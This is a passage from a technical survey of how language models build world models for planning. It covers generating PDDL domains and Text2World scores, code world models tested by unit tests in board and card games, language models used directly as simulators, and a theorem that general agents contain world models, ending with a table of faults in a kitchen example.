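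The plan-review tool gives a separate language model the English description and the plan, but not the PDDL, so that it judges whether the plan makes sense rather than how the action model is written. In one test domain, where a robot sorts rings on pegs, language models often produced plans that moved a ring from underneath another, much like the stacking error GPT-4 made three years earlier. The reviewer can spot this error, and the agent can then add the missing condition to the domain.

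Laule and colleagues tested the system by running its plans in simulated environments that the agent never had access to. With open-weight models, PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of 106 problems in four domains. Their adaptations of earlier extraction methods solved at most 45.3%, while language models that planned directly solved 74.5%. This is good evidence that a flexible repair process helps, though three of the four domains are well-known classics that were probably in the language models' training data. A working plan also doesn't show that the whole domain is right, because an error in an action the plan doesn't use will go unnoticed.

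LODGE also revises its model as it goes, but builds it in layers. The language model first writes a few high-level actions, such as "pick up", and later breaks them down into steps such as approaching, closing the gripper and lifting. Kienle and colleagues observed that the language model defined a few high-level actions more accurately than a full set of low-level ones. Breaking an action down can reveal effects that the high-level version left out, such as a drawer that the robot opened on the way and never shut. LODGE detects these differences and has the language model correct the high-level action. It also runs each step in simulation and compares the predicted effects with the observed ones, but only for the predicates the engineers supplied. The predicates that the language model invented have no test program, so errors in them can go undetected.

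### Scores on Text2World

Most early studies used fewer than 20 domains. Text2World has 103, which Hu and colleagues selected from 1,801 public PDDL files. Six computer science graduates wrote the English descriptions of these domains. They explained each predicate and gave each action a name, parameters and a general description, but deliberately left out its preconditions and effects.

The benchmark first checks whether the generated file parses as PDDL, then compares it with the original. For an action's preconditions, precision P is the share of the draft's conditions that also appear in the original, and recall R is the share of the original's conditions that appear in the draft. The score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Suppose a draft of the kitchen's "pick-up" action omits (clear ?x) but is otherwise correct. It has two of the three preconditions, so P = 1, R = 2/3 and F1 = 0.8. Averaged over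 the three original kitchen actions, the precondition score is 0.93, even though the draft allows the robot to lift a plate with a cup on it. A correct domain that encodes the same facts differently will also lose points.

In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was the best of 16 models, but it scored below 60% on both preconditions and effects without a chance to correct its file. Most of the errors that Hu and colleagues examined by hand were missing preconditions or effects. The benchmark also measures how closely the text of a draft resembles the original, but this is a poor measure of quality. In *Agent2World* (2025), writing the domain in a single attempt gave the highest text similarity (82.8%) of the methods compared, but only 45.5% of the files parsed.

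*Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, for a workshop at the ICAPS 2026 conference on automated planning) tests three procedures on the Text2World domains with nine language models. One writes the whole domain at once, another writes one action at a time, and the last writes each action's parameters, preconditions and effects separately. The table gives averages over the nine models, and its two F1 columns show scores after up to three rounds of correction.

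| Procedure | Files that parse, no correction | Files that parse, after correction | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole domain at once | 32.4% | 87.0% | 57.1% | 60.8% |
| One action at a time | 64.9% | 93.3% | 64.1% | 69.8% |
| One part of an action at a time | 61.1% | 92.7% | 63.6% | 70.0% |

This supports Guan and colleagues' decision, made mainly for practical reasons, to write one action at a time. Splitting actions further brought no clear gain and took about two and a half times as many calls to the language model.

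The advantage of writing one action at a time is smaller than it looks. When a language model wrote the whole domain at once, it often left out the line that declares which PDDL features the file uses, but when it wrote one action at a time, a program added that line automatically. Files that don't parse also count as zero in the F1 scores. Among files that do parse, the F1 gap for preconditions shrinks from 7 points to about 3.

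Every model scored much lower on accuracy than on syntax. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote files that parsed in 99% of domains when it worked one action at a time, but its precondition score was 69.4%. DeepSeek-R1 had the study's highest precondition score, 70.5%. None of the nine models dates from 2026, so newer ones may well do better. PDDLCoder's results suggest that they do, but those results measure whether plans work rather than how closely a domain matches a reference.

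### How much the description spells out

Preconditions scored lower than effects in all three procedures. Tantakoun and colleagues suggest this is because people tend to say what an action does without stating the conditions it requires. The language models used more advanced PDDL features, such as effects that apply to every object of a type, only when the prompt mentioned them.

A more detailed description can help a great deal. One of NL2Plan's test domains is a puzzle about a network of nodes, in which the player exchanges selected nodes one at a time without ever selecting two neighbours. NL2Plan solved one of three tasks from a general description, and all three when the description split each exchange into two actions, removing a node and then adding one.

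The amount of detail in an engineer's description of an action changes what the language model contributes. If the engineer lists every condition, the model only has to translate them. If the engineer writes just one sentence, the model has to supply the conditions itself, which Guan and colleagues recommend mainly for getting suggestions about new actions. In the household domain, GPT-4 made about 45 errors with minimal descriptions and 53 with fuller ones. These counts don't show that shorter descriptions work better, because actions written from minimal descriptions only had to connect sensibly with one another, while those written from fuller ones also had to respect the engineer's stated constraints. Laule and colleagues argue for leaving detail out of a benchmark because hints from experts don't scale and steer the language model towards one reading of an ambiguous text.

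The length of the PDDL is a separate problem, and it affects even the easiest of the three tasks. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, point out that standard benchmarks describe a problem almost line by line, so each sentence becomes one line of PDDL. Given such descriptions and the domain, Gemini 3 Flash translated Blocksworld problems with up to 100 blocks perfectly. Real requests are often much more compact. A single sentence about 10,000 blocks, with all the even-numbered ones in one stack, expands into tens of thousands of lines. In a similarly compact version of Childsnack, the sandwich-making domain, Gemini 3 Flash got 80% of problems with 300 children right, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 90% right. Neither could complete problems with 1,000 children. Jiang and colleagues then had the models write a short Python program that generates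 the PDDL. They report that, with this method, the strongest models lost no accuracy as problems grew on their main benchmark, which has up to 100 children or blocks.

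## World models written as programs

Jiang and colleagues' Python programs generated PDDL, which then went to a planner. A program can also be the world model itself, which the planner runs directly. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models for agents that act through text, describes the language model in this approach as the author of the world model. The resulting program, called a *code world model*, can run without calling the language model again. Researchers at Meta gave the same name to a language model that they trained on records of running programs.

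### The kitchen as a program

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, specifies a code world model by five functions. They give the initial state, the legal actions in a state, the state that follows an action, whether the task or game is over, and the reward, a number for how well it ended. For the kitchen, they fit in a few lines of Python:

```
from copy import deepcopy

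def initial_state():
    return {"on": {"plate": "counter", "cup": "plate"},
            "holding": None, "heated": set()}

def legal_actions(s):
    if s["holding"]:
        return [("put-down", "counter"), ("put-down", "microwave")]
    on = s["on"]
    return ([("pick-up", x) for x in on if x not in on.values()] +
            [("heat", x) for x in on if on[x] == "microwave"])

def next_state(s, action):
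    s = deepcopy(s)
    verb, x = action
    if verb == "pick-up":
        del s["on"][x]
        s["holding"] = x
    elif verb == "put-down":
        s["on"][s["holding"]] = x
        s["holding"] = None
    else:
        s["heated"].add(x)
    return s

def is_terminal(s):
    return "plate" in s["heated"]

def reward(s):
    return 1 if is_terminal(s) else 0
```

The actions work as they do in the PDDL version, but the program uses the condition `x not in on.values()` to calculate whether an item is clear, so it doesn't have to keep a separate "clear" predicate up to date. A language model can still leave out the condition, as GPT-4 did in its PDDL drafts.

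A program can also express arithmetic, chance and hidden information, which basic PDDL cannot, though extensions of PDDL cover some of this. With arithmetic, the heating time could depend on the weight of the food. To handle chance, *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) keeps every function deterministic and adds a player called "chance", whose moves are dice rolls and card deals. In the kitchen, chance could move after each "heat" action and decide whether the fuse blows. Hidden information needs one more function, which returns only what a given player can observe. The state would then include the contents of a closed cupboard, but the robot's observation would not.

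This freedom prevents the planner from inspecting the model's rules. Many classical planners use the listed preconditions and effects to estimate how far a state is from the goal, but a planner given a Python function can only run it and use the output. Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which needs only those outputs. It uses the program to simulate many possible continuations from the current state and records the average result of each move. It then uses more of its remaining trials on the moves that have done well, while occasionally trying those it has tested less.

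World models written as programs can run fast enough for planning. In a small simulation described in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), planning 12 steps ahead with a program took 0.03 seconds. Planning with a language model that predicted each next state took 86 seconds, even though that search looked fewer steps ahead.

### From recorded games to unit tests

Two systems from 2024 established the approach. WorldCoder, by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, has a language model write a Python program from an agent's recorded experience and revise it as the agent explores further. GIF-MCTS, by Nicola Dainese and colleagues, also produces Python models from recorded experience. According to *Code World Model* (2026), it uses Monte Carlo tree search to guide how the code is written. Both systems assume that the agent sees the whole state and that actions are deterministic.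 Lehrach and colleagues extended the approach to two-player games, including games with dice and hidden cards.

The procedure starts with five games in which every player moves at random. The recording of each game, called a *trajectory*, contains the observations, legal actions, rewards and states at each step. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the trajectories, the rules of the game in English and the names of the functions it has to write.

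The language model's first draft of the program often contains errors, so a script turns each recorded transition into *unit tests*, small automatic checks of a program's output. In the kitchen example, one test runs `next_state` on the recorded state and action and compares the result with the recorded next state. Other tests check the legal actions and the reward in the same way. If the program omits the rule that an item must be clear before it can be picked up, it will list picking up the plate as a legal first move. The recorded legal actions don't include that move, so the test fails even if nobody ever tried to lift the plate.

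The error message from a failed test goes back to the language model, which writes a new version of the program. The loop stops when the program passes every test or after 500 attempts. The tests work like the hard critics in the LLM-Modulo loop, but they check the world model rather than a plan. They cover only what happened in the recorded games, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong about other situations.

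### Choosing which program to repair

Lehrach and colleagues compared two ways of organizing the repairs. The simpler one uses a single long conversation, with each new error message added to the end. If the language model makes a mistake, its later attempts build on it.

The alternative is a tree search over programs, which WorldCoder also uses. The system keeps every version written so far, and each repair starts from a fresh prompt containing one program and one of its failed tests. Choosing which program to repair next is difficult because further repairs may not improve the one with the best test score.

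*Thompson sampling* makes this choice partly at random. Each program has a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, which represents how promising the program is. A high test score shifts the distribution up, and repeated repairs shift it down. Before each repair, the system draws a number from every program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest number. A program that passes 95% of its tests will usually be picked at first, but after many failed repairs, a program that passes 80% and has never been repaired becomes more likely to be picked.

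In the five games without hidden information, the two methods performed about equally well. Every program passed all its training tests. On 10,000 transitions from new plays of these games, both methods reached 100% accuracy in four games and above 99.9% in backgammon. Tree search needed fewer calls to the language model in Connect Four, the conversation needed fewer in backgammon and a chess variant, and the two tied in the other two games. These results don't support the claim by Lehrach and colleagues that tree search performed slightly better and needed fewer calls. The team used tree search for the remaining experiments because it can return to an earlier version of the program, which may matter more in harder games.

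### Guessing what the player cannot see

In a card game, a planner can't search from the current state when some of the cards are hidden from it. For example, Leduc poker is a miniature game with two jacks, two queens and two kings, in which each player gets one private card. If a player holds a king, the opponent may hold a jack, a queen or the other king.

For games with hidden information, Lehrach and colleagues have the language model write an additional *inference function*. It takes everything one player has seen and done so far and returns one complete history of the game that could explain it, including the hidden deals and the opponent's moves. The planner draws many such histories, searches forward from each, and combines the results for situations that the player can't tell apart.

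A unit test can check the function that guesses the history without knowing which history is true. The program replays the guessed history from the start, and the test compares the resulting observations and actions with the recorded ones. If they all match, the history is possible according to the program. The test doesn't check whether the function produces each possible history with the right frequency, so a planner may, for example, overestimate how often the opponent holds a king.

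The team also tried a simpler function that guesses only the current hidden state. It is easier to write, but its guess may contradict earlier events in the game.

Lehrach and colleagues call a setting *open deck* when the training recordings reveal every card once the game is over. POMDP Coder, a 2025 system by Aidan Curtis and colleagues, makes the same assumption. In the harder *closed deck* setting, the recordings contain only what one player saw and did, so no test can check the hidden state directly. The remaining tests check whether the inference function and the program together reproduce the player's observations, and whether the program can play random games to the end without crashing. In principle, the language model could pass these tests by inventing a different game that produces the right observations. The English rules and the required functions are meant to make this unlikely.

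With an open deck, the programs correctly predicted at least 98% of transitions in new games, except in gin rummy, where the language model used all 500 attempts and the program was right only 75% of the time. Lehrach and colleagues suspect the cause is gin rummy's scoring, which has several stages and many special cases. With a closed deck, the inference functions for Leduc poker and for Quadranto, a hide-and-seek game on a small grid, still explained at least 95% of new observations. The figure was 67% in Bargaining, where two players divide a set of items, and 10% in gin rummy.

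### Ten games against Gemini 2.5 Pro

Lehrach and colleagues then had their agent play Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the same rules and recordings and chose its moves directly. The agent ran 1,000 simulations before each move. Four of the ten games were new, so the language model couldn't have seen them in training.

The table shows the agent's results over 100 matches going first and 100 going second, using the open deck for games with hidden information. A player forfeits by attempting an illegal move or failing to produce a valid one.

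| Game | Agent's result, going first / second | Forfeits by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | won 5% / 0%, drew the rest | 0 / 0 |
| Connect Four | won 100% / 100% | 2 / 1 |
| Backgammon | won 100% / 100% | 100 / 100 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (new) | won 89% / 93% | 0 / 0 |
| Chess variant (new) | won 100% / 100% | 92 / 97 |
| Bargaining | 8.9 to 3.3 / 8.8 to 4.7 points | 0 / 1 |
| Leduc poker | lost 0.03 / won 1.55 chips on average | 0 / 0 |
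| Gin rummy | won 121 / 123 points on average | 99 / 100 |
| Quadranto (new) | won 91% / 75% | 16 / 0 |
| Hand of War (new) | won 35% / 33%, lost 56% / 62% | 16 / 0 |

The agent matched or beat Gemini in nine games, but its wins in backgammon, the chess variant and gin rummy came almost entirely by forfeit. The players had to work out which moves were legal. A program that identifies legal moves gives the agent a real advantage, but listing those moves in the prompt might have given Gemini much of the same benefit. The gin rummy result is especially weak evidence of skill, because the agent itself forfeited 94% of its games against a planner that used the true rules.

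Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are better evidence for the value of search, because Gemini almost never forfeited those games. Aguilar Martín found the same advantage with smaller models. At Connect Four, a program written by GPT-5.4 mini and combined with tree search won 29 to 1 against GPT-5.4 mini playing directly, which made no illegal moves.

In backgammon, Lehrach and colleagues' agent lost 92% of games going first and 93% going second, although its program had predicted more than 99.9% of test transitions correctly. This contradicts their claim that the agent was about as good as a planner with the true rules in all the games without hidden information.

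Hand of War, the game that the agent lost to Gemini, is a 16-card variant of War. Each player holds three cards and chooses one to play face down. The higher card wins both. After a tie, each player discards a card unseen and plays another. When a player can no longer draw a card, whoever has captured more cards wins. The agent's program predicted 98% of transitions correctly and its inference function explained 94% of observations, yet the agent lost most games even to an opponent that moved at random. Of its 118 losses to Gemini, 50 were forfeits.

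The problem seems to be in the code rather than the game. When the inference function guessed only the current state, it accounted for every observation in the test, and the agent won about 60% of games against the random opponent. The closed-deck version did about as well against that opponent, and when it went second against Gemini, it won more often than it lost. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that the language model could invent a simpler description of the game because it had no recorded hidden states to match.

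The language model also wrote functions that estimate how good a position is, so that the search doesn't have to play every game to the end. The team had no correct answers to test these functions against, so it chose among them by having them compete inside the synthesized program. The functions helped only in the larger tic-tac-toe and Bargaining.

### Noisy and partly visible worlds

A board game has a short list of exact rules, but in a video game dozens of objects move at once, some unpredictably, and part of what matters may be invisible. *PoE-World* (2025) argues that WorldCoder's approach struggles beyond simple grid worlds because it has to find one large program that describes everything.

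PoE-World instead combines many small programs, each covering one regularity. For example, one might state that a player with nothing underfoot falls, and another that a skull keeps rolling in the same direction. Each small program, or expert, gives a probability for every possible next state. The system multiplies these probabilities together, after giving each expert a learned weight:

P(next state) ∝ p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₙ^wₙ

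A next state is unlikely if any heavily weighted expert gives it a very low probability. The result is a probability, so the model can represent chance. The method also handles partial observation. The system builds its models from a short demonstration of an Atari game such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must cross a maze of ladders, ropes and moving skulls.

Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, returned to a single program. Their system picks out the most informative recorded transitions, such as those where objects collide, appear or disappear. It gives these to a language model along with a "skill file" that describes the game's layout, actions and conventions. The language model writes several candidate programs, and the system keeps the one that best predicts held-out recordings. The system can also run a repair loop, but its gains were inconsistent and the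 team left it out of the planning experiments.

To measure fidelity, Dong and colleagues held each possible action for several frames in both Mind-Studio's program and the real game. They counted a prediction as correct only if the player ended up on the same pixel in both. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the program's predictions were correct for 48.7% of the actions that a language model chose after seeing them. When the model used PoE-World's predictions instead, they were correct for 0.3% of its chosen actions. The agent using Mind-Studio's program reached five of eight subgoals in the real game.

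The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. PoE-World's own planner didn't finish in the time allowed, so Dong and colleagues used their planner with PoE-World's predictions. The exact-pixel rule also counts near misses as wrong. And the skill file supplies the coordinates of the maze walls, so Mind-Studio didn't have to learn them from the recordings. PoE-World was still better at predicting randomly played games of *Alien*, and even Mind-Studio got about half its predictions for chosen actions wrong.

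Code can fit individual transitions without capturing the environment's actual dynamics. To address this, *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) first runs experiments to choose among a few program templates, which set the form of the dynamics. It then adjusts the numbers in the chosen template so that predictions stay accurate over several steps rather than just one.

### Does the language model infer rules or translate them?

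Lehrach and colleagues gave their language model a written description of every game as well as examples. They call language models "induction engines", which suggests that the models work out rules from examples, but good programs could have come mostly from translating the text into Python. Aguilar Martín tested this possibility by leaving out a rule.

The test used one of the ten games, a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals are still on the board after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini received recordings of games played under this rule, but the written rules didn't mention it. In 120 attempts with 40, 120 or 200 recorded games, neither model wrote a program that contained the rule.

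If the rule never decides a recorded game, a program with the rule and one without it make the same predictions about the recordings, so no learner could tell from them which program is right. But in the runs with 200 games, the recordings almost certainly included games that the rule decided.

Aguilar Martín then found that the error messages in the experiment were cut short and never showed the correct result. Aguilar Martín fixed this and repeated the test 12 times. The messages now showed, for example, that a game the program scored as a draw was a win for one side. All 12 programs still lacked the rule, though in nine of them the language model had repaired everything else.

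The models also failed to learn the rule from 54 transitions taken from real play and from 120 artificial examples, most of which showed it clearly. The artificial examples used positions that could never arise in a game, and they reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.4's program to 0.4%. When the written rules included the missing sentence, the language model got the rule right on the first attempt.

Tests without written rules support the same conclusion. With the rules, GPT-5.4 mini produced a program that matched all its recordings in at least four of five attempts for each of three games. Without them, it succeeded in two of five attempts for the larger tic-tac-toe and in none for the chess variant or Trike, an obscure board game. Aguilar Martín attributes the two successes to recall.

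This is a preprint by one researcher about one family of language models, and the central experiment omits a single, rather unusual rule. Several repair attempts ran only once per model. A written description that looks complete may make a language model less likely to add to it, which would make examples seem less useful than they are.

Bargaining is a possible counterexample. The "rules" that Lehrach and colleagues supplied were general advice about haggling, such as being patient and starting with an ambitious offer. They omitted the items, the turn limit and the scoring, yet the program included all three and predicted 98% of new transitions correctly. The language model may have inferred them from the recordings, or it may have reproduced them from its training data, because the game's source code is online. The much poorer closed-deck result suggests that it relied at least partly on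 the recordings. A language model can therefore probably infer rules that appear in every recorded game, but an engineer who knows that the microwave cuts out after ten minutes should put that in the description.

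## The language model itself as the simulator

An engineer can also skip the code and use the language model itself as the world model. A search program gives the language model a description of the current state and a possible action, and the language model predicts the next state. In the kitchen, the input might be that a cup is on the plate and the robot picks up the cup. The language model would output that the robot now holds the cup and nothing is on the plate, and the program would use that state to try the next action.

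When the language model itself is the simulator, nobody has to define predicates or functions, so it can predict things that are hard to formalize, such as the page a shop's search box will return or a person's answer to a request. But engineers have no written model to read before planning starts, so they can only check some of its predictions.

### Searching through predicted states

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) introduced RAP, one of the first systems to use the language model itself as the simulator, in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. They argued that language models lack an internal world model, but the world model they added was the same language model, with one prompt for proposing actions and another for predicting what each action leads to.

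RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search, the method that Lehrach and colleagues later ran on generated programs. In each state s, the search follows the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward of the action, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the action there. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, and w sets its weight. When the search reaches a state it hasn't expanded yet, the language model proposes actions and predicts the state after each one. The search then simulates onwards and uses the resulting rewards to update Q.

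In Blocksworld, the reward combined the probability the language model assigned to an action with the number of goal conditions met in the predicted state. With LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta, RAP solved 64% of problems that needed two, four or six steps. Step-by-step reasoning without search solved almost none. RAP also outperformed GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning by a relative 33%.

The language model predicted only the effects of actions, which is less than the paper's title suggests. A program listed the actions that the rules allowed in each state, so the model could not overlook a precondition.

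Web agents usually look only a step or a few steps ahead. *How to Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests a current design of this kind in several environments, including WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent might have to buy red running shoes in size 10 for under $50. At each step, the agent's language model proposes five actions, such as search queries or clicks. A second language model, the simulator, predicts the page that each action would lead to. The agent's model rates each predicted page from 1 to 10, and the agent takes the action whose page has the highest rating. It then sees the real page and starts again, so a wrong prediction can cause a bad choice but doesn't become the starting point for the next prediction.

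### Compounding error

A deeper search loses that protection because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose the language model predicts each step correctly with probability 1 − e, and errors at different steps are independent. A *rollout* (a simulated sequence of steps) of length t is then entirely correct with probability (1 − e)^t. With e = 0.02, this is about 0.67 for 20 steps and 0.36 for 50. For a 20-step rollout to be entirely correct 90% of the time, the language model would need to predict each step correctly about 99.5% of the time.

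Real errors are not independent, so Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, treat the formula as a reference point rather than a bound. In their example, an agent predicts that a door has opened when it is still shut, then keeps planning as if it were open, so one error leads to several more. But if a language model is wrong only about microwaves, all its errors fall in rollouts that use one, and more rollouts are free of errors than the formula predicts from the average error rate.

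*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* compares this kind of prediction with a program in three small simulated worlds: an orchard with shared resources, a software team's backlog of work and bugs, and a hospital triage queue. For each world, a language model received the rules in plain language and wrote a program from them. The same model also used the rules to predict one state at a time. Both methods had to reproduce eight 20-step sequences per world, with every value in every state correct. The programs reproduced all 24 sequences, and step-by-step prediction reproduced none. On average, the first error in step-by-step prediction came at step 1.4 in the backlog, step 2.0 in the triage queue and step 11.2 in the orchard.

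The result is clear, but the experiment is small. The language model was Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, compressed to run on a laptop, and much larger models would make fewer errors per step. The 24 rollouts came from only three programs. A correct program passes all eight sequences in its world, so the programs' perfect score is closer to three successes than to 24. The same people also built the framework and tested it.

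A program avoids compounding error only if its rules are right. The framework accepts a program if it runs without breaking declared conditions, and a second language model can also review it. When a weaker model with 3 billion parameters wrote the programs, the checks accepted all of them, although none was correct in every case.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

Language models get much better at step-by-step prediction when developers train them for it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured the gain in five text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), WebShop, and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). They prompted seven commercial language models to predict the next state, with and without three examples. They also *fine-tuned* two small open models (fine-tuning continues a model's training on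 data for one task). The data for the first four environments came from 40,000 to 70,000 recorded episodes of GPT-4o acting in each.

The first three columns of numbers show how often a prediction matched the real next state exactly. The prompted results are from the best of the seven models in each environment.

| Environment | Best prompted, no examples | Best prompted, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Transfer ratio |
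|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

Part of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning comes from wording rather than knowledge. Exact-match scoring requires identical text, and a fine-tuned model has seen thousands of examples of each environment's phrasing. GPT-5's score in TextWorld rose from 9% to 44% with three examples, which are unlikely to have taught it that much about how the game works. But in StableToolBench, the gap remains large even on a measure that gives credit for matching words. The prompted models all date from 2025 or earlier.

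The last column measures whether a whole sequence of actions from the simulator also works in the real environment. An agent carries out a task inside the fine-tuned simulator, and the researchers replay its actions in the real environment. The transfer ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment. In ALFWorld, seven agents succeeded on 61.5% of tasks in the real environment and 59.2% in replay, a transfer ratio of 0.96.

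These ratios are much better than the compounding formula suggests. At 70.6% per step, only about one TextWorld rollout in six would match the real game exactly for five steps, yet the transfer ratio is 0.92. The errors that matter for planning are those that change which actions work, and many of the mismatches must have been harmless, such as a different description of the same room.

WebShop has the lowest ratio because the simulator can't predict which products a search will return. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, by contrast, the simulator received a full description of the initial state, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen wouldn't have. That description can include things the agent couldn't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

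The simulator is also less reliable for agents that behave differently from the one in its training data. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's episodes had a transfer ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o mini. Training on the same number of episodes from four agents raised the ratio to 0.81. This matters for search, which by design tries actions that a competent agent would avoid.

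A simulator can also help without search, by checking an action that can't be undone before the agent takes it. In WebShop, checking out ends the task. Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With at most two checks, all seven agents did better. GPT-4 Turbo improved from 17.7% to 33.3%, and the others gained 1 to 6 points. More checks didn't reliably help, and with up to 50, GPT-4 Turbo fell to 25.6%.

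*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) applied this kind of training on a much larger scale. Its two models, the larger with 397 billion parameters, simulate seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, websites, Android phones and desktop computers. The team represents screens as structured text rather than images. It used more than 10 million recorded interactions to train the models in three stages. The models first learned from records of actions and their results, then learned to reason at length before predicting, and finally received rewards for accurate predictions.

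The Qwen Team reports that its models simulate these environments better than leading general-purpose models do, but the team built the benchmark itself, and the scores come from judging predictions against a rubric. The team uses the simulator mainly to train agents rather than to search for plans. Training can benefit from simulated conditions that don't match any real machine. For example, an engineer can tell the simulator that the disk is almost full, so that the agent has to deal with a failed installation. A planner, however, needs a prediction of what will happen on the actual machine.

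### Accurate predictions and useful ones

Ashok and colleagues measured fidelity and usefulness separately. For fidelity, a language model scored each predicted observation from 1 to 10 against the real one. For usefulness, they measured the reward an agent earned with the simulator as a share of what it earned with perfect predictions. They tested four language models in five environments: ALFWorld, TextWorld, WebShop, a negotiation, and a word game that involves bluffing.

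They compared prompted simulators with fine-tuned ones and with ones that use *retrieval*, where a program looks up the five most similar recorded transitions and adds them to the prompt. Fine-tuning gave agents higher rewards than retrieval in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and environment. A hybrid, fine-tuned to use retrieved examples, was the best method in 17 of the 20 and reached 77% of the reward possible with perfect predictions, compared with 60% for the next best method.

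Fidelity was a poor guide to these rewards. With Mistral-7B in TextWorld, the results were:

| Simulator | Fidelity (1 to 10) | Share of the reward with perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no examples | 3.45 | 63% |
| Fine-tuned | 4.10 | 57% |
| Retrieval | 4.20 | 55% |

The agent earned less reward with higher-fidelity simulators. Two of the other three language models showed the same pattern in TextWorld, though the differences in reward were small. Fidelity still mattered somewhat, because for all three of these models, the simulator prompted with randomly chosen examples had the lowest fidelity and the lowest reward of the four simulators.

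The mismatch arises partly because the agent uses the predictions only to choose among five actions. If the simulator makes the same mistake about all five pages, the ranking may not change. A single missing detail can matter much more. Li and colleagues explain in their survey that a predicted shop page can look almost identical to the real one but omit the product the user wants. That prediction would score well on similarity but lead the agent to choose a different action.

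### The world model in an agent's choices

There is also a theoretical argument that capable agents must have learned a world model, whether or not anyone asks them for predictions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this claim. They assume an environment with these properties:

- it has finitely many states and at least two actions;
- the agent can see the whole state;
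- the probabilities of what each action leads to never change;
- every state can be reached from every other.

The last condition rules out a kitchen where a plate can break for good.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

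Under these assumptions, an algorithm can estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, using only the agent's choices. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The algorithm offers the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose a microwave's start button works with an unknown probability. The agent can commit either to a run of 100 presses in which the button works at most 80 times, or to one in which it works more than 80 times. If the button works 90% of the time, a competent agent will choose the second. An observer can estimate the probability without asking the agent what it is, by repeating the choice with other thresholds and noting where the agent's answer changes.

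For an agent with no failures and a depth of 101, the bound on the error for this button is about 0.04. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the bound rises to 0.06. Greater depth reduces the error, so even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing useful about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for single-step goals.

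The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the microwave blows a fuse once in 100 uses, the probability recovered from the same perfect agent may be off by up to 0.014, which is more than the probability itself. The recovered model could leave out blown fuses altogether.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of the assumptions and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model. In the original paper's experiments, the algorithms recovered accurate models even from agents that were well below the required competence.

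None of this shows that a language model's stated predictions are accurate. The theorem concerns a model that an observer reconstructs from many choices between goals. When a search program prompts a language model to predict what happens after the robot presses the button, the proof doesn't connect the text it gets back to the choices the same language model would make as an agent. The theorem also applies only to agents that are competent at the goals in question, and researchers would have to establish that competence separately for a language model in a given environment.

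The Qwen Team also cites the theorem to support the claim that an agent able to predict feedback before it acts can in principle do at least as well as one that can't. The theorem doesn't compare such agents, and in some of the tests by Ashok and colleagues, agents earned less with a prompted simulator than without one.

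## How a wrong world model misleads a planner

A planner applies the rules in its model whether or not they are correct, and the damage depends on which part of the model is wrong. Apart from errors about what the user wants, there are four main kinds of error. Small changes to the kitchen example show the effect of each.

### Four faults in the kitchen

In the correct model, the shortest plans for warming the plate have five actions. Each row of the table adds one fault to this model and gives one of the shortest plans under the faulty version.

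| Error | Fault in the model | Resulting plan |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | "pick-up" doesn't require (clear ?x) | pick up the plate, put it in the microwave, heat it |
| Surplus precondition | "pick-up" also requires (clear ?y) | none |
| Missing delete effect | "pick-up" doesn't delete (on ?x ?y); the goal is a hot plate on the counter | move the cup to the counter, move the plate to the microwave, heat the plate |
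| Missing predicate | the cup has a metal rim, and no predicate covers metal | move the cup to the microwave, move the plate there too, heat the plate |

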